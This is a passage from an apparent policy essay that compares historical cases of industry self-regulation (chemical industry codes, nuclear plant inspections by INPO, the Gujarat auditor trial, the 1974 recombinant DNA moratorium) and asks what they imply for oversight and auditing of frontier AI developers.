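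Every member of the main trade association had to adopt six codes with more than 100 management practices, but the codes did not specify how much pollution a company should cut. Each company set its own targets, assessed its own progress once a year, and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. No outsider had to check the report. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never expelled one for falling short of the codes.

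King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether this worked. They used data on the toxic emissions that US factories must report to the government, covering 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of those firms were members at any one time. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry.

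The members were dirtier than similar firms to begin with, and the programme did not make them improve faster. In the simpler analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members. That difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms, so they were cautious about claiming that membership did harm.

King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the programme began. They found that from 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by less than 2. They suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it.

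The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so the association could have pointed to a large, real improvement that its programme had not caused. AI developers' claims need the same caution. If models become harder to misuse after a company adopts a framework, the cause may be the framework, better training methods or pressure from customers.

King and Lenox attribute the result to opportunism. A dirty company could join to look like the clean ones, and a member could adopt the codes without following them. Their study has limits, since their main comparison of firms explained less than 7 per cent of the variation in improvement, and members may have looked dirtier because they reported more carefully.

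It also measured only pollution. The economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later found that members' plants had fewer accidents than comparable plants, though they did not pollute less. One possible reason is that an explosion damages the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms its neighbours. By the same logic, an AI developer has more reason to stop a model from attacking the developer's servers than to stop a customer from misusing the model.

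The industry changed the programme after this research. An industry representative replied in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that the industry had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification.

### Nuclear operators and Peach Bottom

The US nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) draws on well over a hundred interviews to describe how INPO helped transform an industry whose safety practices had been appalling. The title refers to the fact that a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all the operators.

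The US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of its report, describes INPO's inspections at the time. A team of about 20 people, many of them on loan from other operators, examined each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. Each inspection took five to six weeks, including preparation and review, and covered how people behaved as well as the equipment.

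INPO then graded the site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 nuclear utilities in a private room and showed them every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. The industry's mutual insurer also charged less for highly rated plants, and a utility that left INPO would probably have lost its insurance.

Executives of leading chemical companies also pressed laggards at industry meetings, but they had only the laggards' own reports to go by. Nuclear executives had grades from inspectors who had spent two weeks at the plant.

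Even so, INPO's pressure failed for more than two years at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. Operators slept on duty, played video games and held rubber-band fights, according to a timeline from TMIA, a local campaign group. The NRC ordered the plant to shut down on 31 March 1987. TMIA's *Background to the 1987 Shutdown at Peach Bottom* quotes INPO's president, Zack Pate, as calling it "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation".

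In December 1984, INPO's inspectors had found "clear evidence of declining performance" at the plant, according to TMIA. INPO then carried out more inspections, and it met with and wrote to the owner, Philadelphia Electric. The oil spill commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting the NRC to act.

After the shutdown, INPO had much more influence. To restart the reactors, Philadelphia Electric needed permission from the NRC, which King and Lenox, borrowing Rees's description, call a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The company submitted a recovery plan. INPO convened a panel of industry figures, who condemned the plan as seriously flawed, and several of the company's top executives lost their jobs. INPO knew enough about running a reactor to tell whether the management had really changed, and the NRC could keep the plant closed until it had.

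It is hard to measure how much INPO improved safety. Reactors had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns after the 1980s, but every utility belonged to INPO, so there were no non-members to compare. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. INPO was more than 20 years old when workers found the hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse. A good private inspector can also tempt a regulator to do less. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the government watchdog group POGO, accused the NRC of leaving the industry to regulate itself.

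Two cases in *Changing Business as Usual* show what can happen when the government does step back:

- In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman ended the programme in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns had failed to allow for a sharp fall in house prices.
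- Electric utilities persuaded regulators to rely on a voluntary plan for storing toxic coal ash. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of it.

### Promises made under surveillance

The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied whether industrial facilities that had committed to police themselves this way followed through. They sampled US facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003.

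Facilities were more likely to keep their commitment to regulate themselves when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record of obeying the law. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace traditional enforcement.

The results about threats and surveillance are consistent with each other. A company that volunteers may already want to improve, and regular inspections keep it from letting its efforts slip, while a company that signs up to escape a penalty may lose interest once the danger has passed. Because companies chose whether to make the commitment, the study cannot fully separate the effect of a threat from the effect of already being the kind of company that gets threatened.

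The distinction matters for AI because some developers made their promises under pressure. Anthropic published its 2023 policy when no US regulator was threatening it. In June 2026 it promised officials early access to future models while the government was blocking two of its products. If AI developers behave like the facilities in this study, the second promise needs closer checking than the first.

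The AI industry also lacks surveillance of competitors. METR's staff can see much of what happens inside Anthropic, but that doesn't reassure Anthropic that xAI or Meta is keeping its word.

### Who pays the auditor

A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat gives much stronger evidence about inspectors. Since 1996 the state had required its most polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measured the factories' pollution three times a year and reported it to the state regulator. The factories chose and paid the auditors, as AI developers do under the Illinois audit law.

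Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed this for some factories. They worked with the regulator on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, and J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* gives the split: 233 plants at random got the new system, and 240 kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

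- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditor's readings.
- In the second year, auditors also received a bonus for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. They reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulates (dust and soot), but the independent checks showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied.

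The plants with the new auditors then cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation. According to *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013), the regulator had used the reports to enforce the law. In 2015 the regulator made random assignment of auditors compulsory, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

The trial changed several things at once, so it can't isolate the effect of payment alone. But the old system was corrupt even though auditors had no formal obligation to please anyone, which is a warning for Illinois and California. Both states could keep their audit rules and have an agency choose the auditor, with developers paying into a common fund. A developer could object to an auditor with a conflict of interest but could not pick the replacement.

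Repeated checks would need more adjustment. An auditor in Gujarat made many readings, so a 20 per cent chance of a check on each one was a serious threat. With ten false readings, the chance of escaping every check would be:

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11 per cent

If checks had a 20 per cent chance of catching a false report, an auditor who sent one a year about an AI developer would go undetected for three years about 51 per cent of the time (0.8³). There are so few frontier developers that a second team could check part of every report.

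That team would also have a harder job than the engineers in Gujarat, who used the same equipment and procedures as the auditors. An AI model's results depend on how testers prompt it, so the developer would have to keep the exact version the first team tested, along with that team's prompts and settings. The second team could then repeat the first test before trying its own.

Gujarat's auditors also measured pollution against a limit the state had set, whereas auditors in Illinois will rely largely on the developer's own framework. Assigning auditors at random would not make that framework clearer if it is vague.

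### The scientists' moratorium of 1974

Scientists have also held back their own work before any law required it. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in the journal *Science* about recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiments. The first could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the second would give them DNA from animal viruses, including ones linked to cancer.

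Nobody could enforce the request, but no scientist is known to have defied it. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with precautions that became stricter as the risk rose. They still ruled out the most dangerous experiments.

The 1974 voluntary moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments is the closest historical match for an AI developer that delays a model voluntarily, and it had several advantages. Only a small number of laboratories could do the experiments, and their scientists normally published their results, so anyone who broke the moratorium would have had trouble getting credit without admitting the breach. The letter proposing the moratorium also called for an international meeting early the next year, so scientists had an idea of when the wait might end. The moratorium lasted about seven months, and no laboratory was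 losing money by holding back a finished product.

Funding rules then replaced voluntary restraint. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research, issued guidelines that laboratories had to follow or risk losing their NIH grants. Martin Cline, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, lost some of his federal funding after he tried recombinant DNA on two patients abroad in 1980 without the required approval.

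The guidelines did not bind companies that took no NIH money, although many agreed to follow them. Frontier AI developers are in a similar position. The US government could require its AI suppliers to follow their own frameworks, but a company with tens of billions of dollars in sales can afford to lose a federal contract much more easily than a university laboratory can afford to lose its grants.

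### Whether AI developers meet the conditions

In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), King argues that effective programmes have pressure from outside the industry, impartial checks, and a forum for changing the rules. The nuclear and Gujarat cases suggest further conditions.

| Condition | Evidence | Do AI developers meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Others can compare one company's results with another's | INPO graded every site; Responsible Care had no common measure of results | Barely; developers use different thresholds and tests |
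| The company can't choose or dismiss its inspector | Auditors in Gujarat became more honest after a change that included this | No; Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators |
| An authority can act on a bad report | The NRC closed Peach Bottom; Gujarat's regulator enforced its limits | In the European Union, yes; in the United States, only in some cases and under laws written for other purposes |
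| Breaking the rules or leaving is expensive | Nuclear operators could lose insurance, and scientists could lose grants | Rarely; California's fines are small, though European ones are not |
| The worst performers take part | Every nuclear utility joined INPO; poor compliers in the Clean Air Act study often broke their promises | No; several developers have no published framework |
| Careful companies don't lose business to careless ones | Regulation limited competition between nuclear utilities | No |

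Competition is probably the hardest of these problems to fix. A utility could lend engineers to a struggling plant in another state without losing customers to it, because each utility mostly served its own region. But an AI developer that lent its best security staff to a rival might help the rival launch sooner.

A shared reputation could offset some of this. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) points out that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. That gives companies a reason to cooperate, but also a reason to leave the effort to others. The pressure on AI companies has been mixed so far. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several developers, but California sued only OpenAI. Anthropic's shares rose when it announced its delay, and a company that benefits from looking safer than its rivals has less reason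 to make them safer.

Developers could still copy INPO's private meetings of chief executives without a new law. The Frontier Model Forum does not appear to inspect or grade its members, but the members could let a shared team inspect each company and show the results to all the chief executives. If all 20 members of an INPO team worked for the full five to six weeks, one inspection would take 100 to 120 person-weeks. Apollo's planned work at OpenAI comes to about 104 person-weeks, so the effort is feasible, although INPO's inspectors had decades of practice and a much clearer idea of what a safe plant looked like.

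The group would find it harder to punish a company that received a bad grade. King and Lenox note that antitrust law often limits the penalties that competitors can impose on each other, and a joint decision to delay a rival's model could look like an agreement to restrict supply. INPO avoided much of this difficulty because it could take a serious problem at a plant to the NRC, which had the legal authority to close the plant.
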